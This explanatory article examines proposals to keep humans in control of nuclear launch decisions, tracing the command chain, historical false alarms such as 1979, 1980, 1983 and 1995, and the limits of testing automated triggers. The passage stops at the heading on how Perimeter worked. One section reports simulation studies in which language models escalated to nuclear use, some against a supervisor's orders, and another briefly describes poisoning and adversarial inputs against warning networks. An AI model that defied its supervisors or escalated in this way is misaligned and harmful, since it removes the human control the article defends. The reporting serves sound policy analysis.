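# Promises to keep humans in charge of nuclear launch and to keep nuclear weapons off uncrewed platforms

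## What are the two promises, and how does a nuclear launch work?

Nine states have nuclear weapons: the United States, Russia, China, France, the United Kingdom, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. Each runs some form of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), meaning the people, sensors, communications and procedures through which a state detects an attack, decides whether to use nuclear weapons and sends the order. Computers have done part of that work since the 1960s. As software has taken on more military jobs, scholars and diplomats have asked nuclear-armed states for two promises that would limit its role. Under the human control commitment, a human makes every decision to use nuclear weapons, and nothing can set them off automatically. Under the uncrewed platform commitment, no state arms a bomber, submarine or mobile launcher with nuclear weapons unless people are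 aboard.

Paul Scharre and Michael Horowitz, two American scholars of military technology, present both promises in *AI and International Stability* (2021), a paper from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. They offer them as ideas for discussion and recommend neither. Heads of state have since taken up the promise of human control. In November 2024, China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons, as Scharre and Depp recall in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026).

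### What each promise covers

The human control commitment, in the CNAS paper's wording, asks nuclear powers to keep "positive human control" over all launch decisions. "Positive" means that a person has to act before a launch can happen, so silence or a dead radio link never counts as permission. The promise would rule out any automatic trigger, including a "dead hand", a system that could launch without a further human decision once somebody had switched it on. (The Soviet Perimeter system was reportedly a partial version of this.) The aim is fairly narrow, to stop a malfunction from leading to nuclear use with no person in between. A state could automate its radars, the software that sorts their data and the links that carry its orders, and still keep the promise. The promise also doesn't specify which human decides, or how long that human should have to think.

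The uncrewed platform commitment depends on a distinction between two kinds of vehicle. A launch platform carries a nuclear weapon, releases it and can come home: a submarine, a fighter, a bomber, or the heavy truck that raises and fires a mobile missile. A delivery vehicle makes a one-way trip to the target, as missiles, bombs and torpedoes do. The promise covers launch platforms only. States have long sent warheads on that last leg with nobody aboard, and Scharre and Horowitz leave the practice alone. (One passage in their paper speaks of "recoverable delivery vehicles" when it means launch platforms, which can confuse a reader who comes to it cold.)

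The uncrewed platform commitment applies even when a human controls the platform remotely. A country could keep either commitment while breaking the other. If it used a nuclear-armed drone bomber whose pilot released the weapon from a distant bunker, it would keep the human control commitment, because a human made the decision, but break the uncrewed platform commitment. It would do the reverse if it used a fully crewed submarine whose missiles would fire automatically after losing contact with home for long enough.

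The reason for keeping people aboard is that their physical access lets them prevent a launch even after an intruder has taken over the software or the communications link. The CNAS paper treats this as a redundant layer of control. According to the paper, no nuclear-armed state was known to have deployed nuclear weapons on an uncrewed submarine, fighter or bomber as of January 2021, so the promise would not have required any state to give up a weapon known to be in service.

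### A promise or a treaty?

Scharre and Horowitz classify both promises as confidence-building measures, which are steps states take to try to build trust and avoid a war nobody intended, usually through openness, advance notice and monitoring. The CNAS paper uses a list of four types from the scholar Marie-France Desjardins: sharing information, admitting inspectors and observers, agreeing "rules of the road" for military operations, and limiting the readiness or activity of forces. A state can take such a step alone, with one rival or with many.

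The idea grew out of the Cuban Missile Crisis. In June 1963, less than a year after the crisis, Washington and Moscow agreed to set up a hotline between their leaders. The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 regulated dangerous manoeuvres and harassment between the two navies and required them to consult regularly.

Arms control goes further than confidence-building measures. States agree not to develop, produce, field or use certain weapons or features of weapons, and a treaty often provides some way to check compliance. By that definition, the uncrewed platform commitment looks much like arms control, since it rules out a whole class of nuclear-armed vehicles. It still counts as a confidence-building measure because a government could make the promise by simple declaration, without inspectors, and withdraw it later if it came to think such platforms were necessary and safe. The CNAS paper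 presents that reversibility as an advantage.

Scharre and Horowitz also describe a range of forms that the commitment to human control could take. The weakest is a public remark by a general. A formal statement of national policy is stronger, as is a code of conduct among several states, and the strongest is a treaty with verification. "The two promises" can therefore mean quite different undertakings depending on who is speaking, even when the wording is the same.

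### From sensor to launch

Following a launch from beginning to end shows where either promise would constrain it. The American procedure is the best documented. Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, warn that command arrangements elsewhere are opaque and vary a great deal. In India, for instance, only a political council can authorise nuclear use, while an executive council gives advice. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for the US Congress, cites an estimate that American command arrangements include 250 separate systems on the ground, in the air and in space.

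The process starts with early warning, in which satellites, radars and analysts report a possible missile attack. The US Space Force runs radars that detect and track missiles, according to the Congressional Research Service, and satellites detect the heat of a launch. Machines already do most of the detecting. *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (Agahi, 2026) describes the American systems as semi-automated, meaning that they detect and track a possible launch and human operators interpret it.

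A system centred on the Cheyenne Mountain Complex, a bunker in Colorado, then merges the warnings from ground and space sensors, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024). Software can combine the sensor tracks, but people still judge whether they amount to an attack.

If they think it might be one, the president joins an emergency call with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (the country's top military officer) and other commanders. *Strengthening Checks on Presidential Nuclear Launch Authority* (Blair, 2018) gives the fullest account of what follows. Bruce Blair had served as a launch officer for Minuteman missiles, the American land-based nuclear force. The head of Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for US nuclear forces, briefs the president on the options and their consequences. A military aide who stays near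 the president carries the "football", a satchel of war plans with a one-page chart of the main choices. The call is meant to include the country's most senior advisers, but in exercises, and in real alerts over missile activity by North Korea and others, it often failed to reach them in time. On some occasions the president and the head of Strategic Command would have been on their own.

The president alone decides whether to launch nuclear weapons. Advisers can object, but the president doesn't need anyone's agreement, and neither Congress nor the military can overrule the order, as the Congressional Research Service explains. The Senate Foreign Relations Committee (2017) also heard, at a hearing on launch authority, that no general, admiral or defense secretary can order nuclear use. No machine makes any part of this decision, and the human control commitment would keep it that way.

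Next the president has to prove who he is. The Pentagon's war room, which has been listening in, issues a challenge, and the president answers with codes from a card known as the "biscuit". This takes a few seconds. Accounts differ on whether anyone else must vouch for him. Brookings (2020) says the defense secretary "or other official" generally verifies that the order came from the president. Blair calls it a widespread misconception that the defense secretary confirms the order in any way. They could both be right if the "other official" is an officer in the war room. In either version, the check covers only the caller's identity, not whether the order is wise.

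The war room then formats the order and sends it over several channels at once, which takes a couple of minutes. The message is shorter than a tweet and contains the war plan, the time to begin, a code to unlock the weapons and an authentication code. In 1968 the US Air Force began using a computerised network to send such messages (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*, 2019). A person had to start the transmission, but the network could then finish it even if an attack destroyed the command centres.

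Finally, the crews in missile silos, submarines and bombers compare the authentication code with one in their own safe and proceed if the two match. Blair notes that the war room and its backup command posts hold all the codes in the message, while the president holds none. A match therefore shows that the order came from a proper command post, and the crews assume that the president authorized it. Minuteman crews need little more than a minute for their checklist, and as many as 400 missiles could leave their silos within five minutes of the president's order. Submarines could fire in about 15 minutes, and bombers would need about eight hours to reach the borders of their target countries. Using computers, both the United States and Russia can reportedly retarget all their missiles in about ten seconds.

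Read literally, the human control commitment covers only the decision to launch, so most of this sequence falls outside it. If a state replaced its silo crews with an automatic link to the president's order, the change would cause considerable alarm, but a human would still have decided to launch. Su and colleagues find that governments have not yet said which other actions, if any, they mean to reserve for humans.

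### How many minutes are left to decide

A missile from Russian territory would take around 30 minutes to reach the United States, and one from a submarine close to American shores perhaps 15. The Congressional Research Service cites estimates that the president would have less than ten minutes to absorb the information, review the options and choose. Blair writes that in some high-threat situations, the briefing may shrink to 30 seconds and the time for deliberation to six minutes or less.

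By his figures, a response takes roughly eleven and a half minutes, with six for the president, half a minute for the briefing and five for launching the silo missiles. That leaves about 18 minutes of a 30-minute missile flight, or three and a half of a 15-minute one, to detect the attack, assess it and get everyone on the line.

The time pressure exists only if the United States wants to launch its land-based missiles before the incoming warheads arrive. Firing after sensors report an attack but before the attacking weapons land is called launch on warning. American officials tend to prefer the term "launch under attack", because they would act on reports from several independent sensors. Su and colleagues consider that term misleading because the missiles would still leave before anything had exploded. Other countries may be moving in the same direction. Su and colleagues quote a retired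 senior colonel of China's missile force, who put his country's reaction time at "within a few minutes" and said that it could retaliate before an enemy's weapons landed.

A president can also wait after an ambiguous warning to see whether anything lands, if the government trusts its second-strike capability, the ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack. The United States has this capability because its submarines at sea would probably survive an attack on American soil and its bombers can leave their bases early in a crisis.

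Blair doubted that a president would wait before launching. He cites General Lee Butler, a former head of American strategic forces, who said that commanders had never accepted the idea of riding out a first wave and had built a process that pushed the president towards launching early, a pressure known in the trade as "jamming". Defenders of prompt launch, whose case the Congressional Research Service also sets out, reply that the president keeps every option to delay and that his advisers would be unlikely to read doubtful signals as an all-out attack. Both sides agree on what the president may do, but they disagree about how people would behave with six minutes to decide and a room full of officers expecting an answer, which written procedures cannot settle.

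Waiting also risks decapitation, an attack that kills or cuts off the leaders who could order retaliation. The missiles may survive but never receive an order. One traditional remedy is pre-delegation, which gives lower commanders authority in advance to launch under stated conditions. According to Blair's article, American presidents from Eisenhower to Reagan pre-delegated extensively, and Washington cut the practice back at the end of the Cold War because it could weaken civilian control. Pre-delegation is compatible with the human control commitment because it moves the decision to another human, though probably a frightened one with poor information. An automatic launch system addresses the same risk by removing the human from the decision, which the commitment rules out.

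### In, on and out of the loop

Officials often express the commitment to human control using the idea of a "loop", the cycle in which a system senses, decides and acts. With a human in the loop, the system cannot act until a person decides that it should. With a human on the loop, it acts by itself while a person supervises and can step in. With a human out of the loop, it runs without direct human oversight. The three terms correspond to semi-autonomous, human-supervised and fully autonomous systems in an older classification, which the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) used in a 2019 volume on AI and nuclear risk.

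The difference between a human "in" the loop and a human "on" the loop matters greatly for a nuclear launch. Suppose a system detects an attack, starts a ten-minute countdown and fires at the end unless an officer objects. The officer is on the loop, and if he is dead or the line to him has failed, the missiles launch anyway. This system would break the human control commitment because its trigger is automatic, even though its owner could truthfully say that a human supervised it at every moment.

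So it matters that states have not agreed on what "human control" means. Su and colleagues observe that some may equate it with a human in the loop, and others with a human on the loop or some other arrangement. In debates on conventional weapons, some also object that "in the loop" suggests constant human contact with a weapon from launch to impact, which is close to impossible in practice. This difficulty is smaller for nuclear weapons, because the loop that people have in mind ends with the order to launch.

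### Old automation and new

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (2025) opens with the observation that automation and AI have been integral to nuclear operations for decades. This is true but easy to misread, because "AI" covers two technologies that behave very differently.

The older one is rule-based, meaning that human experts write if-then instructions and the machine follows them. Horowitz and colleagues classify nearly all the automation in nuclear forces this way, along with airline autopilots and the controls of nuclear power plants. The American message network of 1968 and a Soviet automated network for broadcasting battle orders were both rule-based. Such systems generally work well in situations their designers foresaw and badly in others. Rules can also produce unwelcome results when the machine follows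 them exactly. After the Cold War, Russia took its missiles off their American targets, but it reportedly programmed them to return to those targets automatically if launched without a flight plan. A missile launched by accident would then fly to its wartime target.

Machine learning dispenses with most of the handwritten rules. Engineers give a program many examples, and the program adjusts itself until it can sort new cases. An image-recognition system may need millions of pictures to learn a single type of object. Machine learning can find patterns that no expert knew how to write down, but, as SIPRI explains, it is opaque. Anyone who can read code can trace why a rule-based system did what it did. With a deep neural network, the type of machine learning behind most recent progress, people can see the inputs and outputs but have great difficulty explaining how one leads to the other, or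 predicting how the system will respond to something unlike its training examples.

Machine learning is slowly entering nuclear command and control, starting with peripheral tasks. Agahi describes software that the defence company Northrop Grumman was developing for the US Space Force in 2024. To reduce false tracks, it uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to judge whether the object is likely to be a missile. The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit has since announced plans for tools that would combine satellite, radar and intelligence data and find connections that analysts might miss. Scharre and Depp judged in June 2026 that AI in nuclear operations was "clearly taking a back seat" at the Pentagon to uses such as planning and intelligence analysis, although some work continued, for example on protecting nuclear command networks from hackers. There is money for larger changes, as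 the Congressional Research Service cites an official estimate of $154 billion for sustaining and modernising American nuclear command and control from 2025 through 2034.

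## Why are nuclear warning and launch decisions hard to hand to a machine?

Nuclear warning systems have given false alarms for as long as they have existed. In October 1960, an American radar in Greenland picked up echoes from the moon, and the system reported a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified documents. Officers soon saw the mistake. No alarm since then has led to a launch, and in the best-documented cases a person had to decide that the equipment was wrong. The nearest thing to evidence on how far software could take over their job is what those people knew and whether a machine could have had the same information.

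Most false alarms are routine. Satellites look for the heat of a rocket motor, but other things on the ground and in the atmosphere give off similar heat. Less sensitive sensors might miss a real launch. *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a Senate investigation, reports that American command posts held 1,544 routine conferences about sensor readings in 1979, and 78 more about detections that might threaten North America. In the first half of 1980 they held 2,159 of the first kind and 69 of the second. They moved up to a "threat assessment conference", which brings in senior commanders, only four times in those 18 months. They had never convened the highest level, which includes the president.

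One of the four came in October 1979, when a west coast radar misidentified a piece of old rocket as a submarine-launched missile about to land off Oregon. William Odom, a White House military aide, was on the call. In *SIOP Changes and Tactical Warning* (1979), he describes hearing NORAD, the US-Canadian warning command, repeat that it had "high confidence in the system" while he wondered how to use the last four or five minutes. The duty officer held back because no second radar had detected a missile and the predicted moment of impact was passing.

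In March 1980, Soviet forces fired several missiles from near the Kuril Islands as part of their training, and the possible paths of one covered Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (Odom, 1980) reported that a conference called to assess the threat ended five minutes later, once officers had worked out that the missiles would land in Kamchatka, in the Soviet far east. The sensors had correctly detected missiles but could not show why they had been launched.

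### 1979: a simulated attack on live screens

On 9 November 1979 the screens at NORAD's headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. *NORAD False Alarm* (Odom, Brzezinski and Brown, 1979) gave President Carter the official explanation, most of it written by Harold Brown, the defense secretary. A test scenario had got into the live warning system, which automatically passed it on to other command centres.

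Engineers were testing software with a simulated Soviet attack, and the simulation somehow crossed to the regular display. NORAD's commander later acknowledged that nobody could reproduce the exact failure. The press reported that somebody had loaded a training tape by mistake, and many accounts still say so, but the National Security Archive calls this a distortion.

The operators could not tell from the display that the attack was fake. But officers at the Pentagon and at Strategic Air Command, then the headquarters for American bombers and land-based missiles, also received data directly from the sensors. Within a minute they noticed that the satellites were working normally and had detected no launches. The radars were also working and had detected no missiles. Brown wrote that officers judged the attack false in under six minutes, while the Air Force Historical Foundation's *November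 9, 1979* gives eight minutes until NORAD's formal assessment. By then ten fighters had taken off, and the president's airborne command post had taken off without him.

Accounts differ on how far the alarm spread. Wright (2015), in *A Nuclear False Alarm that Looked Exactly Like the Real Thing*, writes that bomber crews went to their planes and missile crews went on heightened alert. Brown told Carter in a memo that nobody had raised the alert level of any nuclear force. Brown was writing much closer to the event, but he also had an interest in reassuring the president. Wright adds that officers were sceptical from the start because relations with Moscow were fairly calm that month, weeks before the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan.

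### 1980: a chip that wrote twos

The next failure was in the hardware. NORAD checked its lines to other command posts by constantly sending test messages. These had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the early summer of 1980, a faulty chip in the machine that assembled the messages began randomly replacing some of the zeros with twos. The GAO, the congressional audit office, later told Congress that the chip cost 46 cents.

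At 2.26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. Bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), another memo from Brown to Carter, records that the same display showed 2,020 missiles six minutes after the first false reading. Six minutes after that, the Pentagon's display showed 200 missiles, and then 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly all landed already. NORAD's screen, which received its data by a different route, never showed an attack.

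Hart and Goldwater learned from Air Force staff that all the command posts had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not fit any pattern an attack would produce, and different posts were seeing different numbers. The alert still continued under its procedures. An airborne command post in the Pacific took off only because a conference had convened, and the conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

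This may also have been the night when a 3 a.m. call woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, with a report that some 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. A second call raised the number to 2,200. He was about a minute from calling the president when he learned in a third call that other warning systems had detected no missiles. The National Security Archive dates the calls to November 1979, but Kimball (2019) puts them in June 1980, which seems to fit the hour and the numbers better.

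Three days later the error came back while NORAD was running the same equipment to find its source. Engineers had already installed a software patch to catch it, but the patch didn't work in time to stop bomber crews from starting their engines again. The engineers also couldn't get the suspect chip to fail again in tests. Brown told Carter that his confidence in the computers had fallen further and that he feared repeated false alarms would lead people to ignore a real one.

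Hart and Goldwater insisted that the country had not been in any way close to nuclear war. The GAO later testified that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". The evidence mostly supports the senators, because people still had many decisions to make between starting engines and launching an attack. An automatic trigger would remove those decisions.

### 1983: Petrov and the five missiles

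*Colonel Petrov's Good Judgment* (Forden, Podvig and Postol, 2001) describes a false alarm at a Soviet warning centre near Moscow in the first hour of 26 September 1983. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge when the Soviet satellite system reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. The alert went automatically to the general staff. Petrov decided in less than five minutes that it was false, and he told his superiors so.

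He had several reasons. He expected an American first strike to involve hundreds of missiles, so five made no sense to him. In an interview printed in the Sun Journal, he said that relations with Washington could hardly have been worse, but that one would have to be "completely crazy" to attack like that. He also distrusted the satellites, and the more reliable ground radars showed nothing unusual, as Physics Today's *Nuclear false alarm* notes. Those radars, however, would have picked up real missiles only some minutes later. Finally, he knew the system unusually well. According to Russia Matters' *Nuclear Near Miss* (2018), he spent most of his time fine-tuning its software, and it had entered service in late 1982 before it was fully ready. The supposed missiles turned out to be sunlight reflecting off high clouds.

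The warning system confidently told Petrov of an attack that did not exist, and everything he used to reject the warning came from outside that system. His reasoning could still have been wrong, since an enemy who hoped to kill the leadership first might well begin with a handful of missiles. A different report from him would probably have led to more checking, because Soviet planners had built their forces mainly to absorb an attack and retaliate afterwards. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, writes that nuclear war could easily have followed if Petrov had trusted the machine, but that assumes Soviet leaders would have fired on a satellite warning alone.

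### 1995: a rocket that Russia had been told about

On 25 January 1995, Norwegian and American scientists launched a four-stage research rocket from Norway's coast to study the northern lights. Officers at Russia's Olenegorsk radar station saw a track that closely resembled that of a submarine-launched American Trident missile, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Norwegian Rocket Incident (The Black Brant Scare)* (2022). The scientists had notified dozens of countries in advance, including Russia, but the notice never reached the radar crews, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *When Russian Radar Mistook a Norwegian Scientific Rocket for a US Missile*.

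The alert reached President Yeltsin, who said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time. Russian satellites were still monitoring the American missile fields, and the Nuclear Museum thinks they probably showed him that no full-scale attack was under way. Russia Matters' *The Rocket Launch That Didn't Start a Nuclear War With Russia* (2020) finds from several sources that Moscow quickly realised its mistake and stood down.

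One former CIA official called this the most dangerous moment of the nuclear missile age, but Russian specialists disagree. In the BBC's *'Somebody perhaps decided to test us'* (2026), the arms control researcher Pavel Podvig rates the danger at three out of ten and suggests that officials may have staged the briefcase scene for Yeltsin a day later. Vladimir Dvorkin saw no danger. The sceptics have the better case, given how quickly Moscow stood down. The radar had worked correctly, but its crew had not received a letter that was already somewhere in the Russian bureaucracy.

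### What an alarm is worth

Suppose that a warning system detects 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on one day in 10,000, or about once in 27 years. (These numbers are invented for illustration. The American system did far worse in 1979 and 1980.) If the alarm sounds, how likely is it that missiles are on their way?

The chance that an alarm is real depends on how likely an attack was before the alarm. Suppose a warning system catches 99% of attacks and gives a false alarm on about one day in 10,000. In calm times, if the chance of attack on any day is one in a million, a million days will include on average one attack and about 100 false alarms, so only about 1% of alarms are real. If a crisis raises the daily chance of attack to one in a thousand, a million such days will include about 1,000 attacks, of which the system will catch about 990, and still about 100 false alarms. About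 91% of alarms are then real, although the sensor and the picture on the screen are the same.

If *p* is the chance of an attack on a given day, the chance that an alarm is real is 0.99*p* / (0.99*p* + 0.0001(1 − *p*)). The table adds a second sensor that is equally accurate and whose errors are independent of the first's.

**Illustration: the chance that an attack is under way**

| Chance of attack that day | One sensor gives an alarm | Both sensors give an alarm | Only one of the two gives an alarm |
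|---|---|---|---|
| One in a million (calm) | 1% | 99% | 0.01% |
| One in a thousand (crisis) | 91% | over 99.99% | 9% |

A second sensor helps a great deal, which is why the American system pairs satellites with radars. In calm times, a radar that detects nothing almost rules out an attack. In a crisis, it still leaves a 9% chance of one, which few leaders would find reassuring. The calculation also depends on the sensors failing independently. In 1979, several command centres showed the same attack, but their agreement did not confirm it because they were all displaying the same bad data.

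Improving the sensor helps less than one might expect. Detecting every real attack would leave the 1% figure almost unchanged. Cutting false alarms a hundredfold, to one in about 2,700 years, would raise it to about 50%, so about half of alarms in calm times would still be false. The crisis figure is probably too high, because crises also produce more things to misread, such as exercises, dispersing aircraft and jamming.

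The most important number is therefore *p*, which satellites and radar cannot measure. It depends on what foreign leaders want and fear, and on recent events. Petrov and the officers in 1979 had a rough sense of it. Agahi makes the same point about newer software, which may be good at detecting launches but lack the political and military context needed to determine whether a launch is a threat.

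### A machine for measuring danger

A computer might estimate *p* as well, and the Soviet Union tried something like this. From 1981 the KGB's "main objective" was not to miss an enemy's preparations for a nuclear strike, according to a speech by its chairman, Yuri Andropov (National Security Archive, 2018). Its officers abroad collected signs of such preparations in a program known as RYAN or VRYAN, from the Russian for a surprise nuclear missile attack. The KGB also had a computer model that weighed some 40,000 military, political and economic factors and expressed Soviet power as a percentage of American power.

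The program was biased in at least two ways. Moscow told its officers what to look for, and they sent in the alarming reports that headquarters had asked for, even though they did not believe them. Headquarters then treated the reports as confirmation. The model was apparently also built on the assumption that the United States would be more likely to attack as its lead grew. A weak Soviet economy could therefore appear as a rising danger of war, regardless of US intentions.

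American intelligence took years to understand how frightened some Soviet officials had been. The World's *Declassified document casts a new light on Soviet war scare in 1983* (2015) reports that a secret 1990 review for the White House concluded that the United States may have "inadvertently placed our relations with the Soviet Union on a hair trigger" in 1983. VRYAN expressed the Soviet fear as a number, though it did not cause that fear by itself, and historians still argue about how deep the fear went. A modern model could process far more material with far more subtlety, but its output would still depend on the assumptions of whoever chose its inputs.

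### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Engineers usually come to trust a machine by using it extensively. Airline autopilots have flown millions of flights, and investigators have studied the ones that went wrong. Nobody has a comparable record for nuclear attacks. Horowitz points out that any algorithm that detects them would have to train on simulated data, which raises the risk of a hidden flaw.

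Recordings of missile tests and space launches are plentiful, and Agahi describes how software could compare the heat of a suspected launch with them. Those recordings would teach a program to recognise a missile, but not to tell whether it was part of an attack. The Soviet launches of March 1980, for example, involved real missiles but were for training. Simulated attacks contain only what their designers expect an enemy to do. A program that had learned from such simulations, and saw only NORAD's display on 9 November 1979, would probably have classified the displayed attack as genuine with high confidence.

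It is even harder to show that a system would never launch by mistake. Suppose a government wants to be 95% confident that an automatic trigger would misfire less than once in 2,000 years on average. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, *n* trials without a failure give 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 3/*n*. If each year counts as one trial, the government would need about 6,000 years without a misfire, but nuclear weapons have existed for only 81 years.

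One misfire in 2,000 years is not an especially strict standard. If all nine nuclear-armed states had triggers that just met it, the world could expect a misfire about once every 220 years.

Running 6,000 copies of the software for a year, or simulating 6,000 years at high speed, would find many bugs, and any sensible government would do it. But the copies would share the same design flaws, and the simulations would include only events that somebody had thought of. The designers of the early radars, for example, did not account for the moon. Every major update would also produce a somewhat different system with a shorter record of its own.

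After the American failures, the Air Force spent $16 million on a separate test facility so that nobody would need to test software on the live system. In *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981), GAO judged the failures of November 1979 and June 1980 preventable and expected the fixes to work. GAO was less hopeful about misleading readings from the sensors themselves, since "no system can be built to cover all exceptions". By then NORAD's system had 84 computers and more than ten million software instructions.

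The rule of three applies to people too. They have worked with missile warning systems for about 66 years without a mistaken launch, which shows with 95% confidence only that the rate of mistaken launches is below about one every 22 years. This record does not prove that human control is safe, but it is some evidence that people can handle events nobody planned for, and no automatic trigger has as much of a record.

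### Enemies who want the machine to fail

The errors so far have been accidents, but an enemy would try to cause them. Horowitz and colleagues, writing in 2019, describe two ways to attack a neural network. One is to craft data that the network misreads with high confidence, a weakness for which they knew of no complete solution. The other is to tamper with the training data so that the network learns the wrong thing.

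An enemy might use these methods to hide a real attack, while a third party could fake one in the hope of starting a war between two rivals. It would be difficult to fool satellites and radars at the same time, because the attacker would have to imitate both the heat of many rocket motors and the movement of many objects. But a hacker would not need to fool the sensors if they could break into the software or equipment that handles sensor data, which is where the American failures of 1979 and 1980 began.

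Jacquelyn Schneider, Benjamin Schechter and Rachael Shaffer ran war games with 580 players for *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (2023) to study how people respond to this kind of threat. The players worked in teams as the leaders of a nuclear-armed country in a crisis. The researchers varied whether a team's own nuclear command system had a cyber vulnerability and whether the team could hack the enemy's.

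In the war game, teams that feared hacking did not rush to use nuclear weapons first, as some theorists had predicted. The vulnerability did encourage them to pre-delegate launch authority or automate it. A similar fear, of losing contact with the leadership, lay behind the Soviet Perimeter system. The authors were more worried about the teams that could hack the enemy, because overconfidence in that ability led to more aggressive campaigns against its nuclear forces. Players in a war game know that nobody will die, so the results are better evidence of which options people find attractive than of how often they would choose them. Still, the results suggest a cycle in which fear of hacking leads a state to rely more on software, which is what hackers attack.

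### Language models in simulated crises

Recent research has looked instead at large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which can write plans and advise commanders. Defence companies have formed partnerships with AI developers to build such tools. Fujimoto and Benz (2026) note in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that an American plan for linking all military forces through shared data also covers nuclear command and control. A model could therefore influence nuclear decisions long before anyone proposed letting it make them.

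In an early experiment in 2024, which Fujimoto and Benz summarise, Rivera and colleagues had five models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, play the leaders of different countries. Another model described the consequences of their choices. The options ranged from trade agreements and messages to cyberattacks and nuclear strikes. All five models tended to escalate at first, sometimes suddenly and in ways that were hard to predict. The models chose peaceful actions more often overall, but most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear ones.

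Those models are long out of date. In 2025 Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer ones, including o1 and Claude 3.5, and found similar behaviour. Some models launched nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders, and stronger reasoning did not solve the problem.

In February 2026 Kenneth Payne, a strategy scholar at King's College London, published *AI Arms and Influence*, a study in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played rival leaders in 21 simulated nuclear crises. The models bluffed and reasoned at length about what their opponents believed. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are meant for the battlefield, in about 95% of the games, but all-out strategic attacks were rare. No model gave in to its opponent, although some reduced the level of violence. GPT-5.2 was fairly restrained in open-ended games but escalated much more readily when it faced a deadline.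 This is worrying because a real launch decision may have to be made in six minutes.

These games are limited evidence of how a model would behave in a real crisis. They offer nuclear weapons as an option, and a model may treat the exercise as fiction. Small changes to the rules or instructions can change the outcome. Unless people play the same games under the same conditions, nobody can say whether the models are more aggressive than human leaders would be. The games also test what a model would do as a leader, but not whether it could recognise a false alarm, which is the harder question. Still, the behaviour persisted over two years of rapid progress, which suggests that a more capable model isn't automatically more cautious.

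### The case for more AI in early warning

Less automation is not always safer. Software could have dismissed some of the famous false alarms faster than people did. In 1979 and 1980, officers compared NORAD's data with direct readings from the sensors, which a computer can do in a fraction of a second. NORAD later automated part of this work with programs that checked its outgoing messages against the incoming data. In 1995 the failure was human, and a shared database of planned launches could have identified the Norwegian rocket at once. Petrov's alarm would have been the hardest for software to dismiss, because engineers would first have needed examples of sunlit clouds that looked like missiles.

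The Pentagon is already pursuing tools for sorting tracks and combining data, and Agahi thinks newer AI could also help spot the odd readings that indicate a faulty sensor. Horowitz adds that people make mistakes when they are tired, angry or badly trained. He argues that if software recognised a launch sooner, leaders would have more time to think carefully and feel less pressure to act on a false warning.

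The June 1980 alert lasted 32 minutes, slightly longer than a missile takes to fly from Russia to the United States. If a reliable program had traced the fault in ten seconds, the bomber crews might never have left their barracks. The earlier calculation also supports this use of AI, because a large cut in false alarms raises the value of a warning far more than a slightly better detection rate does.

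Horowitz also doubts that armed forces would be reckless, because they want their systems to work and test them heavily, and because leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. He concedes that people often trust new technologies too much for a time, and that a future officer in Petrov's position might then defer to the machine (an example of automation bias). His argument is good reason to expect caution from a state that feels secure, but it is weaker for one that fears losing its weapons in a first strike.

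The benefits come from software that helps people judge a warning, and a state could get nearly all of them while keeping a promise to leave launch decisions to humans.

### Which difficulties will better AI remove?

Several of these problems should shrink. Programs will misread sensor data less often. Machine-checked proofs can show that software does exactly what its specification requires, which would rule out many programming errors, though not a faulty chip or a bad specification. *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) gives the opacity of neural networks as a reason to doubt their assessments, but they may become less opaque as tools for examining them improve. Developers may also be able to train language models to show more restraint in a crisis.

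It is harder to tell whether better AI would solve the problem of political judgement. A language model can read more news and intelligence than any staff, so it could take account of context that a radar can't. But it would have to estimate the chance that a few foreign leaders have decided to attack today. Those leaders would be hiding their plans, and they might not have made up their minds. There is also no set of past nuclear attacks to check its estimates against. It is unclear whether better AI would make spoofing less of a problem, because it will help attackers as well as defenders.

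Other difficulties will remain even as AI improves. Better AI cannot supply records of nuclear attacks that never happened, or shorten the 6,000 years it would take to demonstrate a very low rate of misfires. Rapid progress may make that rate harder to demonstrate, since each new system replaces one with a longer record. Most technology becomes safe because engineers learn from its failures. NORAD's engineers could see the effects of the 1979 and 1980 faults and repair them because people still decided whether to launch the missiles.

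## Why would a state want an automatic launch system, and has any built one?

No country is known to have gone further towards an automatic launch system than the Soviet Union. Its Perimeter system, nicknamed "Dead Hand", could order a nuclear counterattack after the country's leaders had died. Outsiders know about it mainly from interviews. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, relied on Russians who had designed and operated it, and on American officials who confirmed key details. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that the journalist Nicholas Thompson later spoke at length with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel in the Soviet missile forces. Senior Russian and American officials were still reluctant to discuss it in 2009.

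### How Perimeter worked

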